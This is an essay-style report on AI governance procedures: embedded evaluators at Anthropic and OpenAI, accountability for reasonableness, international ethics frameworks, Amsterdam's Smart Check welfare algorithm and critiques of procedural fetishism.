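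Anthropic's version began with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. OpenAI followed in November, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

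| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| What the company can remove | Material in predefined sensitive categories | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
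| Other limits | Anthropic decides what falls into the categories | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No published results about internal-only models |

Anthropic now has no veto over METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether under the earlier terms, although it removed nothing.

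OpenAI's terms fall short of its promise. The nonprofit Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment apart from computing costs and workspace, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will see the results about internal-only models even if the public doesn't.

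NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about her managers probably wouldn't want that. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

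The rule about confirming employees' statements has a fair purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Mowshowitz is less convinced by Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work, because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

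A right to disclose redactions mattered when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge the conclusions for themselves.

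Even so, the public learned of a discrepancy it would otherwise have missed between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was close to the central estimate but didn't tell readers how uncertain that estimate was.

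In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some METR staff. His point about staff numbers has some force. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

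METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes, since it criticised the company's reasoning in May and again in November. But in November it agreed that the risk was low, so its criticism didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. METR would face a much harder test if it found that Anthropic should delay a valuable model, since the company could respond by ending the arrangement.

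An evaluator in this position can embarrass a company but can't penalize it. Accountability as defined here requires a consequence, so someone else must impose one, perhaps an attorney general who reads the evaluator's report and sues the company for breaking its framework. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, by 15 December. Public funding and a legal right of access would answer much of Gyges's criticism, as long as the companies didn't also write the terms.

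Even with better evaluators, it would still be unclear why a company should set the rules. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. He grants that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary and teach a company to give reasons. But they can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech, because no political community gave it that power. METR can similarly check whether Anthropic kept to its own threshold, but that doesn't entitle Anthropic to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Abiri wants public law to bind companies' rulebooks, and he wants institutions that people already recognise as authoritative to write the important rules.

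## Using one procedure in different societies

Morley and colleagues wanted an approach that could be "adapted and shared across contexts and societies". Suppose a company sells software that helps cities allocate places in care homes for the elderly, and wants to use the same ethics procedure in Helsinki and Seoul. Both cities could follow the same steps: consult families, announce their criteria, record their decisions and hear appeals. They could also have the same duty to give reasons, which would require them to tell a refused applicant why she was refused and answer her objections.

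The reasons themselves may be less readily accepted in another society. Suppose the software gives an applicant a lower priority because she has two grown-up children living nearby. South Korean law obliges adult children to support parents in need, so many people in Seoul would at least see the point of the rule. Finnish law does not, and an applicant in Helsinki could reply that where her children live has nothing to do with her right to care. A procedure might therefore succeed in one of these respects and fail in another when it is used in a new country.

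### Accountability for reasonableness

The most direct test of a shared procedure comes from health care. Daniels and Sabin developed accountability for reasonableness, the standard that Da Silva applied to opaque medical AI, in the United States in the 1990s, while studying how health insurers decided which treatments to pay for. In more detail, its four conditions are:

1. **Relevance.** Decisions rest on evidence, reasons and principles that, as *Promoting community participation in priority setting in district health systems* puts it, providers and users can agree are relevant to meeting health needs fairly with limited resources.
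2. **Publicity.** The public can find out both the decisions and the grounds for them.
3. **Appeals and revision.** People can challenge a decision, propose a change and get a reasoned reply.
4. **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

In the care-home example, the city would publish the rule about children and its reason for adopting it. An applicant who hasn't spoken to her son for twenty years could appeal, and an ombudsman could make the city answer her. Publicity serves part of the purpose of procedural regularity, and relevance is a version of public reason for a single service.

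Some critics doubt that the four conditions are enough. One proposal adds a fifth, empowerment, because people with little power may be unable to use the other four.

### The REACT project in Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia

In 2006, researchers took the accountability for reasonableness approach to three mainly rural African districts through REACT, a project funded by the European Union. Health services in Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom had already tried the approach. *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* (Byskov, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) describes what happened in Mbarali in Tanzania, Malindi in Kenya and Kapiri Mposhi in Zambia, each with between 241,000 and 342,000 inhabitants.

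The researchers first surveyed 2,000 people in each district and studied how health managers made decisions. None of the districts met the four conditions, although official policy in all three countries called for public involvement. In each district, three or four senior health managers and one or two researchers then formed a team to introduce the conditions. Each team repeatedly described how its district made decisions, compared this with the conditions and tried to improve the process. The project paid for meetings but gave the districts no other money. In July and August 2010, the researchers interviewed 54 people about the results.

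Health workers and community representatives in all three districts already held values close to those behind the approach, and nobody seems to have rejected it as foreign. Some of its assumptions were new to most of them, such as the idea that no choice of priorities is absolutely right or wrong, and they needed time to see how to apply the approach in daily work.

The approach went furthest in Kapiri Mposhi, where the same director stayed in charge throughout. Staff from health centres and members of neighbourhood committees joined planning meetings that only a few officials had attended before. When some of the workers who sprayed houses against malaria performed badly, managers traced the problem to unclear hiring rules. They drew up transparent criteria and had outsiders help oversee recruitment. According to Byskov and colleagues, all the applicants accepted the results, and the teams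 worked better afterwards. The director's style may explain much of this. One provincial official said REACT had "just supplemented" good local leadership.

Very little changed in Malindi. The district medical officer was transferred three times, and each transfer left a gap of two or three months. Violence after the 2007 election and a split in the health ministry disrupted meetings too. The team recorded only three meetings, compared with 18 in Mbarali.

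The mixed results in Mbarali are the most useful for anyone copying a procedure. Managers said in 2008 that they would invite women, young people and people with HIV to planning meetings, but the meeting records show they didn't. The managers explained that they lacked the authority and that people expected payment for attending, which the project didn't offer. Instead, they visited twelve villages and added some of the villagers' concerns to the district plan. Community representatives finally took part in planning for 2011/12.

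The managers also translated the district's priorities from English into Kiswahili and pinned them up in hospitals and village offices. *Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania* (Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues, 2011) reproduces part of a notice. It lists activities and their costs, such as ten days of training in emergency dental care for three clinicians, but doesn't explain why the district chose dental training over something else. The three districts adopted the procedure's steps much more fully than its duty to give reasons. Byskov and colleagues found that none of them systematically published its reasons or criteria.

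Hardly anyone in Mbarali commented on the notices. Managers told Maluka and colleagues that giving opinions was a new culture for the public, but hospital workers said they were afraid their bosses might recognise their handwriting. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019), a review of social science research from five regions, warns against this use of "culture". It describes a doctor in California who wanted to know which Mexican beliefs kept a patient from bringing his HIV-positive son for treatment. The man drove a bus for low pay and couldn't afford to miss work. An organisation that gets no complaints in a new country should check whether complaining is safe and affordable before it attributes the silence to culture.

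Enforcement was also weak. The board that should have approved Mbarali's health plan never received it, according to one of its members. The central government dictated many priorities and often sent money late, so managers hesitated to announce plans they might have to drop. A local office that uses an AI system designed abroad could have a similar problem, because it can't give honest reasons for criteria it didn't choose.

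The evidence for improvement is fairly weak. The researchers compared each district with its own past, not with districts outside the project, and 24 of the 54 people interviewed belonged to the health teams that were supposed to change. Byskov and colleagues acknowledge that people may have said what the interviewers wanted to hear and that the project was too short to show any effect on health. Their reports of failure are more convincing, because the researchers helped run the project and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems.

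### Official procedures for AI

Governments and international bodies now offer procedures for AI that many countries can use. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) helps governments judge whether their laws and institutions are ready to apply the recommendation. About 50 countries are using the method, according to indicelatam.cl, a website about AI in Latin America. Chile finished first, in under a year, with a consulting firm working for UNESCO alongside a government ministry. India's report drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). Cambodia has completed an assessment, and Cuba was preparing one, so very different governments can use the same steps. But the assessment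 examines a country's institutions, and a person whom an AI system has refused cannot use it to get an answer.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a long questionnaire about individual AI systems, mainly for officials who buy them. They first explain why they need AI and confirm that they won't use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance. They then work through each of UNESCO's principles, listing safeguards and possible harms. UNESCO describes the assessment as "not a universal tool" and expects each country to adapt it. The officials decide how much to consult the public, and UNESCO encourages them to publish the completed form.

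The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It accompanies a treaty on AI whose signatories, according to LexBlog, include Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements: analysing the system's context, consulting the people it may affect, assessing the risks and planning how to reduce them. Users judge each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether it can be reversed, and how likely it is. They also reflect on how their own backgrounds may stop them from noticing harms to others.

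HUDERIA is not binding, even on countries that join the treaty. Its users decide whether to consult anyone, and they may leave out any part of the method. It recommends publishing the findings "where appropriate" and leaves legal remedies to existing law.

China's procedure is compulsory. Rules from 2023 require many organisations that do sensitive research to have an ethics committee, and ten government departments adopted more specific rules for AI in March 2026. Under these rules, institutions are primarily responsible for reviewing themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The reviews consider human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether people can control and trust the system, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The introduction to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence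 Technology Ethics Management Services*, an American research centre's translation of the 2025 draft, adds that committees must confirm that the technology doesn't undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

Under the 2023 rules, a committee has at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. It publishes its procedures and reports to a national platform every year. A researcher whose project it rejects can appeal to it in writing, and anyone can report a violation. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. Zhu (2026) reports in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* that the new AI rules single out systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour, state of mind or health.

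| | Who decides | Who may object | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO readiness assessment | The government and UNESCO, often with a contractor | People they consult | A national report |
| UNESCO impact assessment | Officials buying the system | People they consult | The completed form, if the officials publish it |
| HUDERIA | The authority or project team | People the team consults, and anyone with a claim under existing law | The findings, "where appropriate" |
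| Chinese ethics review | A committee the organisation sets up or hires | The applicant; anyone may report a violation | The committee's procedures |

All of these except the readiness assessment leave the main decision close to the organisation that wants the system, which Ethics as a Service was meant to avoid. Each neglects different conditions set by Daniels and Sabin. HUDERIA covers consultation and publicity in detail but has nobody to enforce them. China has several ministries to enforce its reviews, but the committees justify their decisions mainly to the state. The family of someone refused a care-home place could report a violation, but the review rules would give them no right to learn the committee's reasons or appeal against its approval of the software.

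### The same words with different meanings

Procedures in different countries often refer to the same principles, which makes them look more alike than they are. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared the eight principles of a Chinese government committee with the seven requirements of a European Union expert group. Both include fairness and privacy. The European text explains fairness in terms of people who may suffer discrimination, for example because of gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese text refers to reducing differences between regions, upgrading all industries and preventing data monopolies. The European group also made a stronger demand, that AI must be fair, while the Chinese committee wanted developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible".

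Fung and Etienne found an even wider gap on privacy. The European requirements protect people's data from both companies and the state, but the Chinese principles protect it only from companies and criminals. A care-home company could therefore promise to respect privacy in both places, follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions about giving the police access to residents' records. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has since narrowed the legal difference by also covering state bodies, though with broad exceptions.

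It is less certain that culture explains these differences. Fung and Etienne attribute the Chinese view of privacy partly to a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of the family and the state, and cite surveys showing high trust in the government. But people may be reluctant to criticise a one-party state in a survey. Fung and Etienne also note that the Japanese, who share much of the same tradition, trust their government less than many Europeans do. Hagerty and Rubinov would add that no society has one fixed set of beliefs, so a company shouldn't treat a government's list of principles as the view of everyone it governs.

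### Asking the same questions in several countries

It is better to ask people what they accept, using the same method everywhere. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions about chatbots with roughly 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read the same balanced briefing, talked in small groups, put questions to experts and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could behave like a human and draw on a user's past conversations, as long as users knew about it. Meta and Stanford later held a similar forum on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants preferred agents adapted to their own culture or region over a single standard version.

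The steps of a deliberation can work in quite different countries, including a monarchy without a national elected parliament. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because telling users about something burdens nobody very much. OpenAI's exercise in 19 countries may also have understated disagreement, because everyone who took part could read English.

Differences were much clearer when people had to choose between lives. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports on an online game in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The game collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players nearly everywhere tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle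 Eastern countries, and the preference for sparing women was stronger in a group that included much of Latin America.

These players chose to take part, were often young men and didn't discuss their choices, so the game measured preferences rather than considered judgements. A preference isn't a public reason either. In any country, an elderly pedestrian could reasonably reject "most players would save someone younger" as a reason, and a German government commission said in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by age. The result mainly suggests that the care-home company should ask each city about hard choices, such as whether to put an 80-year-old in slightly worse health ahead of a 65-year-old.

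### Free and equal citizens

The main philosophical objection to sharing the procedure is that it assumes a particular kind of citizen. Rawls described public reason as something that free and equal citizens of a constitutional democracy owe one another because they hold political power together. The subjects of an absolute monarchy or a one-party state don't hold power in this way, and their rulers may deny owing them any reasons. Someone who sincerely believes that the clergy should govern isn't reasonable in Rawls's sense. It therefore seems that a company that applies public reason everywhere must either ignore such people or require them to accept a liberal view of citizenship before the discussion starts.

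Rawls offered a partial answer in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), arguing that liberal countries should respect some nonliberal societies, which he called decent. His example was an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office. Kazanistan doesn't attack other countries, protects basic human rights, tolerates other religions, and consults every group through representatives. People may dissent, and officials must listen and give a conscientious reply. Rawls also described a separate kind of public reason for relations between countries, in which peoples, rather than individual citizens, treat one another as free and equal.

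The duty to hear objections and answer them is close to Daniels and Sabin's appeals condition, and Kazanistan could fulfil it in allocating care. So the procedure may not require a liberal democracy. But Rawls's theory is about what countries can demand of each other, and a country's tolerance of Kazanistan doesn't settle what a company owes an applicant there. Liberal critics also object that the theory lets a government treat its own people unequally. A group's representatives may not speak for every member, such as a daughter who doesn't want to give up her job to look after her father. And a state that punishes people for objecting isn't decent by Rawls's definition, so his answer doesn't cover every country where AI companies do business.

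Confucian philosophers have a different answer. In *Public Reason Confucianism* (2016), Sungmoon Kim argued that citizens of East Asian democracies share certain values and habits, including respect for parents and elders, even if they are Christians or Buddhists. They can therefore use these values as public reasons, whereas a strictly liberal state would avoid appealing to them. On this view, a city in South Korea could defend its care-home rule by appealing to what children owe their parents, provided that citizens could dispute the city's interpretation of that duty as equals. A woman might reply that in practice the rule assigns the work to daughters.

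Kim's account is a good reply to the claim that public reasons must be Western. It doesn't show that public reason can work without democracy, because Kim insists on democratic equality. Fung and Etienne, by contrast, associate Confucianism with rule for the people by a competent elite. Confucians evidently disagree about democracy, so a government can't settle whether it is needed by declaring its tradition Confucian.

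Others think that people can agree on practices without agreeing on why. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that members of a UNESCO group in the 1940s with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked them for their reasons. Charles Taylor later developed this idea, arguing that a Buddhist and a Western liberal could support the same norms for reasons found in their own traditions. REACT supports this idea to some extent, since health workers in three countries accepted the four conditions without first agreeing on a political philosophy.

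A procedure based on public reason requires people to give reasons, so agreement on practice is not enough. Two cities can adopt a right of appeal for different reasons, but an official who hears an appeal must still decide whether "she has children nearby" is a good enough ground. Officials could also accept bad reasons that are locally popular, such as the view that unmarried mothers deserve lower priority. A shared procedure therefore needs some fixed limits, like UNESCO's exclusion of social scoring and mass surveillance, and even these depend on agreement about what the terms mean. China belongs to UNESCO, yet *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (Gwagwa and Mollema, 2024) describes China's use of AI in surveillance and its social credit system as a violation of human rights.

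### Whose values a procedure carries

Gwagwa and Mollema also criticise the United States, the European Union and China for exporting their own approaches to regulation, while Africa and Latin America mostly have to import one. For example, a company in Nairobi that wants European customers has to follow European rules that Kenyans had no part in writing. They call this cultural imposition and compare it to colonialism without equating the two. They also connect it with hermeneutical injustice, which here means that people lose the use of their own concepts for describing what happens to them, or that others don't accept those concepts as knowledge.

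A procedure can favor one society's values over another's even if it doesn't mention any values. Suppose it lets each person object to a company's use of their data. A village that regards its medical history as common property has no way to object as a village, and the company may record that nobody complained. Gwagwa and Mollema cite demands from the global South for data rights that belong to groups. A procedure designed around individuals would leave out these rights.

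One proposal for global rules on AI has two principles. One is procedural consensus, in which an inclusive international institution should coordinate regulation and set essential standards that regions could adapt. Under this proposal, however, countries must first reach recognitive consensus by identifying the important benefits and harms together. A procedure can deal only with problems that somebody has recognised. If rich countries draw up the list, a fair process may address their fears about future AI while neglecting, say, the effects of disinformation in Kenya.

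This is a strong objection to treating a procedure as neutral, though their own solution has a similar weakness. They want the United Nations to make rules that bind countries or at least strongly guide them, with the EU taking a leading part in setting standards because of its expertise. They expect this to restrain the EU, since it couldn't be "a player and a referee simultaneously". But those who help write the rules often benefit from them. They hoped to influence the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, but the version governments adopted in September 2024 isn't legally binding.

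A company can still use their order of work. Before taking its Finnish procedure to Seoul, the care-home company could ask families, care workers and residents there which harms worry them, and only then show them the Finnish list. It could give people from both cities the same ten difficult cases and see where their reasons differ. It could also let families or neighbourhoods complain together, and send complaints to someone outside the care service, so that a nurse who objects to the software doesn't have to worry that someone at work will recognise her handwriting.

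## When every step is followed and the result is still bad

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, and the officials in charge seem to have wanted their procedure to work. They consulted widely, tested for bias, corrected some of what they found and ran a pilot, but the model still treated some groups worse than others. This failure differs from the many that happen because somebody evades a procedure or skips a step.

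### Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's initial review. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

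Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual factors. The model used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations.

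The city also chose a measure of fairness and gave a reason for it. It wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of every group, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated and the city wanted to spread that harm evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
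|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. The model was biased against foreigners by the city's measure, but against Dutch applicants by the measure in the middle row, since flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged foreigners to have done nothing wrong.

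The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council's 15 members included welfare recipients and their representatives, and the city first showed them the plan in the autumn of 2021. Their comments led the city to drop several factors, including age. But in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, and they thought using an algorithm for that was disproportionate. The city carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said the group had too much emotion about the benefit system for all its members ever to have supported the idea.

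In May 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications and had investigators re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made serious errors, and more weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had made none. It did the reverse for Western applicants.

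In tests, the reweighted model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Amsterdam then used it on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the project in a public register of algorithms, explains that an employee checked each flag before any full investigation.

| | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
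| Nationality with more wrong flags | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex with more wrong flags | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more and was no better at finding applications that needed checking. According to Lighthouse Reports, part of the explanation is probably that the model's cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but the reason the bias reversed is less clear.

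Chance may have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 30 and 36.6 per cent, the women's rate would also be 22 per cent higher than the men's, but a fair model would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 200.

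In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, though De Koning accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

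### Whether the procedure worked

One could argue that the procedure failed, since the city did nearly everything experts recommend and still did not get a fair model. Three reviewers had approved the project. The group that told the city to stop represented the people the model would score, but it had no power to make the city comply.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the idea was bad from the start. He warned that correcting for nationality could still leave, say, migrant women worse off, and that this would be hard to detect. With 1,600 applicants, it would indeed be hard. Dividing them by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups of about 67 people on average. If the model wrongly flags one person in ten, each group has about six or seven wrongly flagged people, too few to show any but the largest differences. Lighthouse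 Reports later found that the reweighting had widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, makes a different criticism. She and her colleagues learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it. She worries that all the protocols hid political questions, such as when the city may profile people at all, and says "that's something you cannot put into a checkbox".

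On the other reading, the procedure served its purpose, as a clinical trial does when it shows that a drug doesn't work. Amsterdam found out within months that its model did not work and dropped it. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

The second reading is right about the pilot, which was a real test that could have failed. But the Participation Council objected to scoring applicants at all, and no test for bias could answer that objection. The procedure was a much better way to find out whether the model worked than to justify it to the people it would score. Even the decision to stop depended on one politician. Officials who had seen the same results disagreed about what to do next, and a different politician might have given them their extra year.

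Stopping the pilot did not make the system fair either. The city went back to its caseworkers, and its own analysis found that they wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Its ethics procedure applied to new software, so it did not cover the caseworkers' bias, which was older and equally measurable.

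### Procedural fetishism

In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute uses "procedural fetishism" for excessive faith in safeguards, the assumption that transparency and due process are enough to restrain powerful companies and governments. She accepts that procedures can make decisions more accurate and consistent. But she goes further than Hart's point that a cruel rule can be clear and faithfully applied. She argues that procedures actively help the powerful, because they look neutral, make people feel that someone is in control, and keep everyone busy with details. For example, people usually stop debating whether a system should exist once they are arguing about how to audit it.

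One of her examples is the European Court of Human Rights' ruling on mass surveillance by British intelligence agencies. In her view, courts in such cases examine how strict the safeguards are and avoid asking whether the surveillance is necessary or achieves its purpose. Another example is the EU's AI Act, which she criticises for ignoring the mining, energy use and badly paid labour that AI depends on in poorer countries. She also argues that Facebook's Oversight Board draws attention to individual decisions and away from the company's business practices.

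Some of her other examples fit less well. In 2019 Google set up an outside council on AI ethics and refused to explain how it had chosen a member whose views on LGBT rights its employees opposed. It dissolved the council after employees protested. An announced procedure for choosing members would have helped. IBM supplied video surveillance technology to police in the Philippines and defended the deal as serving "legitimate public safety activities". IBM seems to have had too few limits of any kind, rather than elaborate safeguards to hide behind.

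Zalnieriute instead wants substantive limits, including an international treaty that binds AI companies directly, bans on some uses of data, and breaking up and taxing large technology companies. Amsterdam's experience partly supports her view. The city spent years on how to score applicants fairly and far less time on whether to score them at all. But it was only because of the procedure that anyone had the figures that led to the project's end.

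### How paperwork comes to count as proof

The best-known research on empty procedures concerns American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little detail about how to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity officers and internal complaint procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, in *Working Law* (2016), called these symbolic structures, because they show attention to the law whether or not they reduce discrimination. In an earlier study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked.

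The Supreme Court strengthened this tendency in 1998 by allowing employers to avoid liability in some harassment cases. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. This gives employers a stronger reason to have a complaint procedure than to make it one that employees trust.

Applied to AI, the process Edelman describes would go like this:

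1. Legislators write a broad duty, for example to take "appropriate" measures against bias.
2. Companies ask lawyers and compliance staff what this means. They recommend things a company can document, such as an assessment form, a training course and a responsible officer.
3. Consultants sell the same package to other companies until it becomes normal practice.
4. A judge or regulator who can't tell whether a model is fair asks instead whether the company did what careful companies do.
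5. Once the judge accepts the package, other companies learn that it is enough, and adopt it for that reason.

The judge's question in the fourth step is sensible at first. Suppose 50 of 100 lenders are careful, and that 40 of the careful ones and 10 of the careless ones carry out impact assessments. A lender with an assessment then has an 80 per cent chance of being careful. Once courts reward assessments, all 100 lenders carry them out. The chance then falls to 50 per cent, the same as for a lender picked at random, so an assessment is no longer evidence of care, even if the form is unchanged.

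The law professor Ari Waldman found something similar in privacy law. As Zalnieriute summarises his work, companies built checklists, toolkits, privacy offices and training but did little to protect consumers, and lawmakers and judges treated these structures as best practice. She adds that 26 recent studies of European and American privacy laws found no meaningful effect on people's privacy. Empty compliance could explain this, but so could regulators who rarely punish anyone.

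Auditors have their own reason to rely on paperwork. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that because auditors can't examine everything an organisation does, they examine its internal controls, such as a manager's signature on a form. This gives the organisation an incentive to make its work easy to audit. American meat inspectors were in much the same position with the plants' safety plans.

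Technology companies can also have an ethics procedure that doesn't change the product. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry. Many could describe in detail how they measured problems but knew little about what product teams did with the results. One person, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

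The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that such procedures can still help. Some companies required essential changes before release, and a formal release process gave ethics staff more bargaining power. These staff were most persuasive when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. Other concerns rarely got priority.

### Records, stopping rules and limits on results

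Defenders of procedure can reply that even a dull record may be useful to someone later. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents on request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so its staff ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. The tests revealed the extra burden on parents.

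Records can also help people in court. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a dispute over the hours of home care that Arkansas allotted to disabled people. Documents disclosed in a lawsuit showed that the state's algorithm assigned too few hours and failed to account for some conditions. After a federal court found a due process violation and a state lawsuit invalidated the algorithm, Arkansas replaced it in 2019.

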